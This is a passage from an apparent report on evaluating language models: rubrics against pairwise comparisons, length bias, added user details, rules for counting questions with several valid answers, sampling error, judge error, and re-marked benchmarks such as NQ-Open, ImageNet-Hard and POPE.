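| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that a method put the three levels in the intended order, and −1 means that it reversed them. The gap between 0.150 and 0.908 is so large because each ranking combines many judgments, which magnifies a moderate advantage in single judgments. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If each comparison is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority will be right more than 90% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority will be right about 64% of the time.

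The rubrics did badly partly because they often failed to distinguish between responses. When Yang and colleagues compared responses from different levels on one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The laptop rubric has the same weakness, since every sensible recommendation gets full points for being real and affordable. Such criteria catch bad answers well but may not help much in choosing between good ones. A different rubric might have done better.

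The comparisons also confounded quality with length, since the better response was longer in 99.3% of pairs. The excellent response won 70.3% of these comparisons, so the lawyers were not simply choosing by length, which would have made it win almost every time. But when Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker response to make it the longer one, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 such pairs, the excellent response won only 43.7% of the time.

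Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length by assuming that it helps the longer response as much as it hurts the shorter one. If Q is the advantage from everything else and L the advantage from length, both in percentage points, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7.

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so the excellent response would win about 57% of comparisons between responses of equal length. That is not far above the 54.2% for the rubrics, but the two figures cover different sets of pairs, and length may have raised the rubric scores too. The 95% confidence interval for Q is also wide, from 0.7 to 13.2. The lawyers may have been right to prefer some of the longer responses, since the rewriting could have added useful analysis.

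The study is good evidence that comparisons are faster and more sensitive to differences between competent responses. It is weaker evidence that they measure usefulness, because the "right" order was the one the researchers had asked the model to produce, and no client used the work. The lawyers also could not mark two responses as equally good.

### Different methods for different questions

Factual questions and requests for advice may need different methods. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MinosEval*, had GPT-4o sort questions into factoid and non-factoid before marking the answers. One of their factoid examples asks in whose honour the Taj Mahal was built, and in which century. A language model turns the reference answer into key points, here Mumtaz Mahal and the century. For each point, a classifier estimates the probability that the response entails it and the probability that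 the response contradicts it. The score is the average over all K points of the first probability minus the second:

score = (1/K) Σ (entailment − contradiction).

A response that names Mumtaz Mahal but gives the wrong century gets nearly 1 for the first point and nearly −1 for the second, or about 0 overall. One that names her but omits the century gets about 0.5. The rule therefore penalises a false statement more than an omission, which seems right for facts.

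For non-factoid questions, a model writes five sample answers, from excellent to bad, and uses them as a guide to rank all the responses together. The table shows the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between the resulting rankings and people's. The simple methods used GPT-4 to score responses one at a time, compare them in pairs, or rank them all at once, without sorting the questions first.

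| Test | Best simple method | MinosEval | MinosEval, questions sorted by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignBench | 51.5 | 54.9 | 57.4 |
| GaokaoBench | 64.7 | 65.8 | 70.3 |
| ANTIQUE | 68.9 | 68.8 | 69.9 |
| TREC-DL-NF | 73.0 | 69.6 | 73.1 |

With automatic sorting, the method beat the best simple method on two of the four tests. GPT-4o sorted between 91% and 98% of the questions correctly when given five examples, and its mistakes hurt the results, as the last column shows. These models are old, and newer ones may sort better. But Fan and colleagues acknowledge that some questions fit both groups. The student with $600 asks one of them, since the price is a fact and the choice between two affordable laptops is partly a matter of taste.

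The results for ANTIQUE suggest that the sample answers helped more than the key points. On the non-factoid questions, which make up about four fifths of the test, the method scored 75.9, compared with 68.5 for simply ranking all the responses. But it scored only 69.9 on the whole test, even with perfect sorting. If these are averages over questions, it must have scored about 45 on the factoid questions, while simple ranking would have scored about 69. The key points did better on AlignBench, where they beat simple ranking on factoid questions by 51.7 to 49.0.

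The method also doesn't allow ties, so it has to rank one of two equally good laptops second. This makes it a poor fit for questions with several valid answers, which it is meant to handle.

### Adding details about the person asking

Evaluators who grade usefulness need to know who the answer is for. Malaviya and colleagues tried supplying this information. They had language models write follow-up questions for each query, with a set of possible answers, and picked one answer to each question. A request for a five-day trip through Switzerland, for example, came with a budget, preferred activities and travelling companions. Annotators checked whether each response fit these details, then chose the better response or a tie.

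The study used 1,881 queries and three pairs of models from 2024. Sometimes only the markers saw the details, and sometimes the models being tested saw them too. The table gives the results for GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash, as percentages of queries on which a majority agreed. People marked the responses to 100 of the queries.

| Who saw the details | People: GPT-4o / Gemini / tie | Judges: GPT-4o / Gemini / tie |
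|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40.2 / 48.8 / 11.0 | 39.1 / 53.0 / 7.9 |
| Only those marking | 40.9 / 50.5 / 8.6 | 53.7 / 46.0 / 0.3 |
| Those marking and the systems | 52.8 / 33.0 / 14.3 | 68.1 / 31.8 / 0.2 |

Malaviya and colleagues conclude that added details can reverse a ranking. This clearly happened with the judges, because the winner changed in the second row although the responses were the same. Among people, the ranking reversed only in the third row, where the systems had written new responses, so GPT-4o may have been better at using the details, a useful but different skill. The same thing happened with Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large. Gemini's original lead among people was also small, since the percentages correspond to 40 wins for Gemini and 33 for GPT-4o.

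People and judges also used ties differently. When both the systems and the evaluators had the details, people called between 14% and 20% of the comparisons a tie, more than without the details for all three pairs, while the judges almost stopped declaring ties. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that judges check each stated condition and so magnify small differences, while people see two responses that both suit the traveller. If so, a judge's clear preference may be weak evidence of which itinerary a person would find more useful.

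The details did make some judgments less superficial. Explanations based on style, length or formatting became 5 to 7 percentage points less common. Agreement between people also rose for every pair, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant.

Agreement was modest, at 74% to 76%, even when the systems and annotators both had the details. Agreement here means the share of the three annotators who chose the most popular option, averaged over the queries. Three people choosing between two responses by coin toss would score 75%, or about 69% if each also chose a tie one time in ten. Without the details, the annotators scored between 66% and 71%, hardly more than chance would predict.

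The details also change what the test measures. A chatbot that is told the student's budget can be judged on how well it uses the figure, but many people won't mention a budget. A good chatbot might then ask about it or offer choices at several prices. Malaviya and colleagues found signs that responses written without details best suited Western users with middle to high incomes. This finding is tentative but worth investigating further, because it came from a judge's ratings, which correlated only weakly with people's ratings on income (0.28).

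### Whether votes on subjective questions are arbitrary

Zhao and colleagues make the more basic criticism that choosing the better response to an open-ended, subjective question is such a poorly defined task that votes will always be somewhat arbitrary, even if every voter tries hard. One voter may care about style and another about the range of views, and the vote doesn't record which.

They tested this with four computer science students who were keen on the subject, had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. The students rated responses to questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" on five qualities. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two people.

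| Models | Thesis | Organisation | Reasoning | Perspectives | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

The average is about 0.06, which is close to chance. Agreement was low even for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was a much stronger model. Four students are too few to establish how most people would judge, but the study shows that goodwill and ample time are not enough to produce agreement.

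Bad votes are hard to remove because random clicking and sincere disagreement look much the same. Even a small share of careless votes can change a model's ranking. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of a set of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones, two of the three models they followed moved five places.

Rubrics or added details can narrow the task, but dividing a judgment into parts does not by itself make people agree. The students' task was already narrower than an ordinary vote, because they assessed each quality separately. Zhao and colleagues chose this design because earlier studies had found low agreement on overall preferences. However, "reasoning" and "perspectives" are still broad terms that two people can apply differently. A criterion such as "costs at most $600" leaves much less room for different interpretations.

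The lawyers' rubrics had more specific criteria, and lawyers who scored the same responses agreed moderately (0.442). This figure isn't directly comparable with the students' kappas, but it suggests that specific criteria help. Yet scores from the same rubrics barely recovered the intended order of quality. People can agree on whether a response meets a list of criteria even if the list leaves out much of what makes one response better than another.

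The evidence from added details is also mixed. Malaviya and colleagues report agreement of 77% to 83% when the two responses differed in how many of the stated conditions they met. They present this as agreement between people, but their baseline is identical to the one for judges, so it is unclear whose agreement improved. Either way, the gain is largest where one response fails a condition that the other meets. If both responses recommend affordable laptops with good batteries, knowing that the user wants those features would do little to help annotators agree.

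As in EfficientQA, disagreement about single responses does less damage to a ranking of systems. In the test with lawyers, a lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the others only 66.2% of the time, yet the combined comparisons recovered the intended order almost perfectly. Zhao and colleagues say that arbitrary votes are not "noise", because such votes can show that two systems are about equally good. But combining votes cancels out voters' leanings only when they point in different directions. If most voters prefer longer responses, more votes will make the ranking more stable without making it a better guide to usefulness.

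The student with $600 could therefore benefit from both methods. A short rubric can reject any answer, however well written, that gives false specifications or recommends a laptop that doesn't exist or costs too much. Annotators can then compare the remaining answers, with a tie option for models A and B. None of these studies tested that combination on recommendations, although Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to guide comparisons.

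## How the counting rule changes an accuracy figure

Even with careful marking, the same answers can produce quite different scores depending on how the markers' verdicts are counted. Strict scoring, lenient scoring, exclusion and automatic credit all treat single-answer questions the same way. They differ only on questions labelled as having multiple valid answers, so four numbers are enough to calculate all four scores.

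Let m be the share of questions with the label, and let a be the system's accuracy on the rest. On the labelled questions, let k be the share of answers that match the key and v the share that are valid, including those that match. In the table's invented example, a test has 1,000 questions, of which 200 have the label (m = 20%). The system gets 640 of the other 800 right (a = 80%). On the labelled questions, 60 of its answers match the key (k = 30%) and 180 are valid (v = 90%).

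| Rule | Formula | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring | (1 − m)a + mk | (640 + 60) / 1,000 = 70% |
| Lenient scoring | (1 − m)a + mv | (640 + 180) / 1,000 = 82% |
| Exclusion | a | 640 / 800 = 80% |
| Automatic credit | (1 − m)a + m | (640 + 200) / 1,000 = 84% |

The same answers score 70% under one counting rule and 84% under another. Someone who saw the first figure in one company's report and the second in another's would probably conclude that the second company had the better system.

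Lenient scoring exceeds strict scoring by m(v − k), here 12 points, because 120 valid answers are missing from the key. Automatic credit adds another m(1 − v), or 2 points, for the 20 invalid answers. No two of the rules can differ by more than m, so the choice matters little when few questions have the label. *SanSi* (2026), a report on a small language model, has a comparable case with unanswerable questions, which make up 3.8% of its test. It gives the model's lead over a rival as 13.5 points on all questions and 13.3 on the answerable ones.

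Exclusion and lenient scoring give similar results in the example only because v is close to a. If half of the answers to labelled questions were valid, lenient scoring would give 74%, while exclusion would still give 80% and automatic credit 84%. The exclusion and automatic credit scores don't depend on what the system answered to the labelled questions. They always rank systems in the same order, because automatic credit is m + (1 − m)a, which rises with a. But automatic credit makes the gaps between systems smaller, so a five-point lead under exclusion becomes a four-point lead when m is 20%.

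### The same choice in exams

Examiners have long had to deal with questions that turn out to have no single right option. They can leave such a question unscored (exclusion) or count every option as correct (automatic credit). *Effects on Score Distribution of Deleting an Unkeyable Item From a Test* (Dorans, 1983) analysed both remedies with data from the SAT, the American college admission test.

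*A Practical Guide to Grade Adjustment or Curving* (Mehvar, 2025) compares the remedies on simulated marks for 20 students and 25 questions, one of which only five students got right. The weakest student, with nine points, was one of the five. Dropping the question lowers that student's mark from 36% to 33.3%, while giving everyone credit leaves it at 36%. Mehvar calls the effects on individual marks drastically different, but by the argument above, both remedies put the students in the same order.

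Mehvar advises dropping a question only if it is fundamentally flawed, and says a teacher could count every answer as correct if several are correct. If only two of four options are defensible, counting every answer would also give credit to students who chose one of the other two.

Accepting a second option can greatly change the top of a ranking. In India's 2024 medical school entrance exam, the testing agency ruled that a physics question had two correct answers. The Supreme Court took expert advice and told the agency to accept only one. The number of candidates tied for first place then fell from 61 to 17, according to Outlook India.

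### Labels assigned after the answers

The formulas assume that whoever labelled the questions did not know which ones the system got wrong. Suppose instead that a judge looks only at the 160 wrong answers to single-answer questions and decides that 16 of those questions should have had the label. If the judge also accepts the 16 answers, the lenient score rises from 82% to 836/1,000, or 83.6%. If the evaluator excludes the 16 questions, the exclusion score rises from 80% to 640/784, or 81.6%.

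The higher exclusion score is misleading even if the judge is right about all 16 questions. The judge relabelled a tenth of the questions it looked at, and the label might also fit a tenth of the 640 questions the system got right. Removing those 64 as well would leave 576 correct answers out of 720, which is 80% again.

Lenient scoring is easier to justify, because a valid answer deserves its mark whenever someone notices it. But a judge who rechecks only the answers marked wrong can undo unfair rejections, not unfair acceptances, so the score can only rise. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, warns against the same practice in its 2007 guidance on evaluating diagnostic tests. In its example, a new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of 220 patients. Rechecking the nine disagreements raises the apparent agreement to 219, although both tests were wrong about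 seven of the patients on whom they agreed.

The FDA adds that even a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. If the judge in our example tossed a coin for each of the 160 wrong answers and accepted 80 of them, lenient scoring would give an accuracy of 90%. Excluding those 80 questions instead would give 88.9%.

Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026), in *BioEVAL*, guarded against this when they reviewed a bioengineering test after 21 models had answered it. They mixed the 20 questions that the fewest models got right with 20 that every model got right, and sent them to 17 experts without saying which were which. The review recommended revising or removing 16 of the hardest questions and five of the easiest. The experts' reasons included ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives such as "most effectively enhances", and more than one defensible answer.

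Ye and colleagues removed all 21 questions, which reduced the test from 380 to 359. The best model got 90% of the remaining questions right, or about 323. Every model had correctly answered the five easy questions among the 21. If the best model had missed the other 16, which were hard, it would have scored 328/380, or 86.3%, with the 21 questions included.

The blind review makes it more credible that the 16 questions were faulty, since the experts could not reject questions just because the models had missed them. But the selection was still uneven, because nobody reviewed the other 340 questions. Experts objected to a quarter of the easiest 20 questions, and if they objected to the same share of the 340, about 85 more would need revision. Ye and colleagues plan to have experts review every question in future versions and to freeze each version before testing any model on it.

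A model's score can also rise when the people who write the labels see its output. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes, a task with several plausible answers. Workers who saw a model's suggested tags often adopted them, and the model scored significantly higher against the resulting labels. The models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, are old, but people would probably adopt plausible suggestions from newer models too.

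### A reversed ranking

The counting rule can also decide which system wins. Suppose the label marks only open questions, which again make up 20% of the test, and two invented systems have these results:

| | Single-answer questions | Open questions | Exclusion | Lenient scoring | Automatic credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 85% | 60% | 85% | 80% | 88% |
| System B | 80% | 95% | 80% | 83% | 84% |

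A leads by five points with exclusion, and B leads by three with lenient scoring. The leader changes because A is the better choice for looking up dates and names, while B gives valid advice far more often.

With lenient scoring, the ranking of A and B depends on the share of open questions. If m is the fraction of questions that are open, A scores 85 − 25m and B scores 80 + 15m, so they tie when m is 0.125. A would lead on a test with 10% open questions, and B would lead on one with 15%. Lenient scoring therefore calls for caution too, because the mix of questions in a test often reflects what was easy to collect.

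Close rankings are especially easy to reverse. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) reports that two models, Phi and DeepSeek, differed by only 14 correct answers on 5,761 questions. Yet on 2,158 of those questions one model was right and the other wrong, so one model alone was right on 1,086 and the other alone on 1,072. Excluding 15 of the questions that only the leader got right would put it second.

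### What guessing would score

Accepting more answers also helps systems that guess. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of marking methods, notes that a random guess scores 1/n on average when a question has n options and one right answer. If c of the options count as correct, the average is c/n. With four options, accepting a second one raises the guesser's average score from 25% to 50%.

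Suppose 20% of the questions on a four-option test are labelled as having no single correct answer, and each of these has two acceptable options. Random guessing scores 25% with exclusion or strict scoring, 30% with lenient scoring and 40% with automatic credit. A score of 45% would therefore be 20 points above chance with exclusion or strict scoring, but only 5 points above it with automatic credit.

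One traditional remedy for guessing is to deduct marks for wrong answers. *Formula Scoring of Multiple choice Tests* (2025), a teaching module on exam scoring, gives the deduction as 1/(n − 1) for a question with n options, which makes the average gain from guessing zero. With four options, a guesser gains one mark a quarter of the time and loses a third of a mark the rest of the time. But if two of the four options count as correct, the guesser gains a third of a mark on average under the same deduction. To make the average gain zero again, the deduction would have to be c/(n − c), where c is the number of correct options, or one mark here.

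Another remedy is to report the guessing score g beside the system's score s, or to rescale the result as (s − g) / (1 − g). Rescaling changes a score of 70% to 60% if guessing gets 25%, and to 40% if guessing gets 50%.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) makes guessing harder by having groups of questions share a larger pool of options. On MMLU-Pro, this lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 89.8% to 88.6%, and that of the weaker Gemma 4 26B from 72.5% to 51.8%. Some of the drop may be due to more tempting wrong options rather than fewer lucky guesses. A larger pool is also more likely to contain a second valid answer. The paper therefore uses three models to look for one, flags a question if two of them find one, and compares the results with and without the groups that contain flagged questions.

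The laptop question has no list of options, so g has no obvious value. An evaluator could instead test a system that recommends the same popular $550 laptop to everyone. If that system gets 70% of the laptop questions right under lenient scoring, a chatbot that gets 80% is only 10 points better than giving everyone the same answer.

### Sampling error

A test is a sample of the questions someone might have asked, so part of any score is luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual standard error for questions marked right or wrong. If a system scores s on N independently chosen questions, it is

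√(s(1 − s) / N).

Excluding 200 of 1,000 questions makes the accuracy figure slightly less precise. At 80% accuracy, the standard error rises from 1.26 to 1.41 points, and the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors each way) widens from about ±2.5 to ±2.8 points. Excluding half the questions would widen the interval by 41%.

The choice of rule matters much more in our example, where the four scores span 14 points. A larger test would reduce the sampling error but would not bring the scores closer together.

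Real sampling errors can be larger than this formula gives. Questions that share a passage or a template are not independent, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a reported standard error of 1.26 points were too small by that much, the true figure would be between 2.1 and 3.2 points.

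When two systems answer the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference between their marks on each question, because this partly cancels out the effect of which questions happened to be chosen. B's three-point lead under lenient scoring has a standard error of about 1.7 points if we treat the two scores as separate samples, so the lead could be due to chance. If we use the per-question differences and the systems' marks have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

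Comparing A and B separately on each kind of question is even more informative. Without pairing, A's five-point lead on the single-answer questions is 2.6 standard errors, and B's 35-point lead on the open ones is about nine. The combined score is the least conclusive of the three comparisons because the two leads partly cancel out.

### Errors by the judge

Only lenient scoring requires someone to assess answers outside the key, so it also suffers most if that judge is too generous. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate the effect. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of the valid answers and rejects a share q₀ of the invalid ones, and the true share of valid answers is v, the share it accepts will on average be

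p = q₁v + (1 − q₀)(1 − v).

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that judges of feedback on students' programs correctly identified over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% marked our 200 labelled questions, it would accept about 93.9% of the answers when 90% are valid, and 85.5% when only half are. A 40-point difference in the share of valid answers would therefore change the score by only about eight points, and lenient scoring would come close to giving every answer credit automatically.

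Solving the equation for v gives a correction:

v = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

To use the correction, an evaluator has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from a sample of answers that people have also marked. For this judge, the denominator is only 0.21, so the correction makes any error in p nearly five times as large. With 200 questions and p at 85.5%, the corrected figure of 50% would have a standard error of about 12 points, even if the evaluator knew q₀ and q₁ exactly. The correction therefore does not remove the need for a better judge. It also assumes that the human verdict is correct, which is harder to justify for the laptop question than for arithmetic.

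### What to report

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by publishing the two parts of the score separately. In the example at the start of this section, the two parts are 640 correct answers to the 800 single-answer questions (80%, standard error 1.4 points) and 180 valid answers to the 200 labelled questions (90%, standard error 2.1 points), with 60 of the 180 matching the key. A reader can work out all four scores from these figures.

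Evaluators should report, alongside the accuracy figures, the share of questions labelled as having no single correct answer, who labelled them and whether the labellers had seen any answers. The FDA similarly asks for the number of patients a study planned to test, tested, analysed and left out. EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, a guide to reporting medical studies, asks authors to give both the number of unclear results and the reasons for them. In a language-model test, the reasons would show whether the evaluator left out a question because it was ambiguous, depended on taste or had a faulty key.

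If markers disagree about some answers, the evaluator can report a range. The FDA suggests that a study with unclear results might report its figures twice, counting the unclear results once as positive and once as negative. Suppose the markers disagreed about 20 of the 200 answers, and a majority accepted ten of those. Rejecting all 20 gives a lenient score of 81%, and accepting all 20 gives 83%. If nobody has checked the answers outside the key, the evaluator can only say that the lenient score lies between the strict 70% and the 84% from automatic credit.

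*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that anyone reporting a score marked by a model state whether the score is corrected, how large the human-marked sample was, and how often the judge model wrongly accepted or rejected answers. It also warns against assuming that these error rates are the same for every system. When two systems are nearly equal, a judge that is even slightly more lenient with one can put the wrong one ahead.

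The evaluator still has to choose a headline figure, and the right one depends on what it is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. If that wider range is what people ask chatbots, open questions may make up more than 20% of it. When accuracy is reported separately for each type of question, readers can weight the figures by their own share of open questions. Someone who expects 60% of their questions to be open would calculate an accuracy of 70% for system A and 89% for system B.

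## What happened to scores and rankings when answers were marked again

Systems A and B swap ranks under lenient scoring because the example makes B far better at open questions. To learn whether real systems differ that much, researchers have to re-mark existing answers. They have done this with search questions, word puzzles and photographs, and most scores rose, a few by very large amounts. But much of the rise came from correct answers in unexpected wording or from mistakes in the answer key, and we can't learn much from either about questions with several valid answers.

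### Twelve systems from 2023 and earlier

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) collected answers from 12 systems to 301 random questions from NQ-Open, which uses the same Google searches that AmbigQA draws on. Ten systems looked up passages of text before answering. The other two were versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT that answered from memory, one of them after seeing 64 sample questions with answers. All 12 are long outdated, so their scores are only of historical interest.

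Two of the researchers judged all 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. They could search the web, but they didn't know which system had given an answer or whether it was in the key. A third person settled the 202 cases where they disagreed. The researchers then added every accepted answer to the key and scored the systems again. The table shows six of the systems.

| System | Exact match | After human marking | Rise in points |
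|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 58.8 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 41.9 |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 19.9 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% | 18.6 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 73.1% | 22.3 |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 12.9 |

The 12 systems' scores rose by an average of 24 points. InstructGPT with examples went from second-last to first, but its lead is only eight questions and could be due to chance. The version without examples had a huge rise because it tended to write long statements, and a reply such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" fails exact match if the key has only "1995". The sample answers presumably led the other version to give shorter answers.

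Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. If C pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings, D pairs are in opposite orders, and there are P pairs in all, then

τ = (C − D) / P.

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones and, on average, 0 for two random ones. (Some versions of the formula adjust for ties.) Kamalloo and colleagues report a tau of only 0.23 between exact match and human marking. In their published scores, 39 of the 66 pairs of systems keep their order, 24 reverse and three involve a tie. Seventeen of the 24 reversals involve one or both versions of InstructGPT. Among the other ten systems, tau is about 0.64, so exact match was a mediocre guide to the ranking of systems that answered in a similar style, and a very poor one when styles differed.

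### Why exact match had rejected correct answers

Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 distinct answers that people accepted but exact match rejected. Of these, 50.3% meant the same as a reference answer, as with "ordinary citizens" and "citizens". Another 15.0% differed from the reference in level of detail, and about 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. One wrong reference answer named "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, when the right answer was "Mestizos".

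The remaining 20.6% were answers to what the paper calls list-style questions. Some of these questions are open. For example, one asked for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and the key left out "the United States Postal Service", which was a good answer. If the same proportions hold for the average rise of 24 points, list-style questions account for about five of those points. This estimate is rough because an answer that ten systems gave counts only once among the 493. It may also be too high for open questions, since the category includes two-part questions where the system only phrased the two parts differently. In EfficientQA, only 6% of a small sample of such answers came from open questions.

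A language model that compares answers with the key can correct most of the mistakes about wording, but it helps less with open questions. As judge, GPT-4 still rejected 137 of the 493 answers, including roughly half of the answers to list-style questions (about 50 or more). A judge can also be too generous. InstructGPT scored its own version without examples nine points above the version with examples, whereas people scored it four points below. InstructGPT had accepted 30 long answers containing claims that the annotators could not support.

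Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the exercise with 444 questions from an older competition, after other researchers had removed the ambiguous and outdated ones. The answer key used patterns that allowed for variations in wording. Human marking still raised scores by an average of 9.9 points, but the seven systems kept their order, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. Better keys and clearer questions therefore made the ranking more stable, but the scores were still inaccurate.

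### Re-marking against the key and against the facts

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, marked five systems' answers to 3,020 search questions and 1,938 trivia questions, and published the results as a dataset called EVOUNA. They compared human marking with a program. For the four chatbots and language models, the program only checked whether the reply contained a reference answer, so answering in a full sentence lowered scores less than if the whole reply had to match. Human marking raised scores by 10 to 17 points on the search questions and by 7 to 8 on the trivia questions.

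The paper says that the two methods rank the systems very differently, but its figures show little difference. The order is the same on the trivia questions. On the search questions, one of the ten pairs of systems switches order because ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 overtakes an older system called FiD, so tau is 0.8.

The human markers for EVOUNA judged whether answers agreed with the reference answers, even when the references were wrong, so their results don't show the effect of lenient scoring. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) comes closer to showing it. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 of 998 sampled EVOUNA answers, without seeing the references. The paper estimates that about 30% of the answers marked wrong in EVOUNA are correct, and that about 4% of those marked right are incorrect.

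If these rates were the same for every system, the ranking wouldn't change. A system that scored s would now score 0.96s + 0.30(1 − s), which rises with s. For example, scores of 80% and 65% would become 82.8% and 72.9%, so the gap would shrink from 15 points to about 10.

The corrections probably reflect many errors in the answer key as well as valid alternative answers. In a smaller study of a different set of answers, Feng and colleagues checked the reference answers for 52 questions. They found that 11 lists of reference answers were partly wrong and only four questions were ambiguous.

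### Word puzzles with one intended answer

At the other extreme, some test designers try to leave only one valid answer. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) presents 200 Dutch puzzles, each with three clues to a single word. In one, the clues are a football coach, a drink like eggnog and a profession, and the answer is "advocaat". The models tested gave 18,866 distinct wrong answers. The researchers checked 532 that came up at least six times and decided that only three deserved credit. They found four more by looking closely at the answers of three models and one person. Accepting all seven barely changed the scores.

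This is good evidence that careful writing can almost eliminate the problem for questions of this kind. But crediting the few exceptions mostly benefited strong models. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol was marked wrong on 28 puzzles, and three of those answers turned out to be valid, which is worth 1.5 points. Fietje 2 Instruct, a small Dutch model, was marked wrong on 188, and none of those answers deserved credit. The key's missing answers therefore made the gap between the two models look slightly smaller than it was. If the same share of every system's errors had turned out to be correct, the key would have overstated the gap instead.

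### Photographs with wrong or incomplete labels

Image tests make it easier to tell wrong labels from incomplete ones, because people can go back to the picture and record everything in it. Each photograph in ImageNet has one stored label, although many show several objects. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that an earlier classifier had failed to recognise. About half come from ImageNet, and a separate project, ReImageNet, had people draw a box around each noticeable object in them and name it. According to these annotations, 32% of those images had no correct label in the answer key.

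Guo then scored 103 image classifiers in two ways. The first accepted the original labels, even when they were wrong, plus any class that people had found in the picture. The best classifier's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. The second accepted only classes that people had found, and used only the 4,767 images where they had found at least one. The best classifier's score then rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain includes zero.

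The gain was small because two large corrections nearly cancelled out, which means the classifier's original score had been almost right by luck. The classifier got credit for 26% of its former errors, which added about 9 points, and lost credit for 13% of its former successes, which removed about 8. Anyone who only adds answers to a faulty key will miss the second correction. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) describes a fairer procedure for questions that ask for every member of a set. The researchers pooled the stored answers with those of the tested systems and sorted them all into the same three groups: match, debatable or no match.

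The ranking of the classifiers changed much less than their errors did. When only classes present in the picture counted, tau between the old and new rankings was 0.93, so about 3.5% of pairs of classifiers switched order. No classifier in the top ten moved more than two places. Tau was 0.90 on a sample of 598 images from all of ImageNet-Hard, for which language models that can read images supplied many of the corrections.

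Guo's accuracy figures don't separate images with wrong labels from those with several valid ones, but he also counted the two groups separately. In ImageNet's ordinary test photographs, 11.1% of the labels are wrong, while 30% of the photographs have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Among the photographs that all of 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% have a wrong label and 26% have a correct label but show several objects. At least in this collection, an evaluator who examines only the questions that every system misses will find mainly wrong answer keys, and could underestimate how common multiple valid answers are.

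#### A ranking that did not survive

Rankings changed far more in another image test, POPE, which asks models whether a given object is in a photograph. Each of its three versions has 1,500 questions with the stored answer "yes" and 1,500 with "no". In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check all 500 photographs and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. Of the stored "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong, such as one that counted a scooter as a motorcycle, and 13.8% were ambiguous, such as one that depended on whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Only 1.7% of the "no" answers were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers and removed the ambiguous questions.

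POPE ranks models by F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of objects it finds. After the answers were marked again, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, even though its score rose from 90.1% to 91.3%. InternVL2.5-78B moved from twelfth to second as its score rose from 88.7% to 94.1%. Of the 136 pairs among all 17 models, 66 reversed order, so the old and new rankings were almost unrelated (tau is about 0.03).

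The faults in the key had favoured models that say "yes" easily. InternVL2.5-26B said "yes" to 54% of the questions and the 78B model to 44%. The 78B model appeared to miss an average of 254 objects in each version of the test under the old key, but only 78 after the changes. Many of its apparent mistakes had been "no" answers about objects that were absent, or present only by a loose definition.

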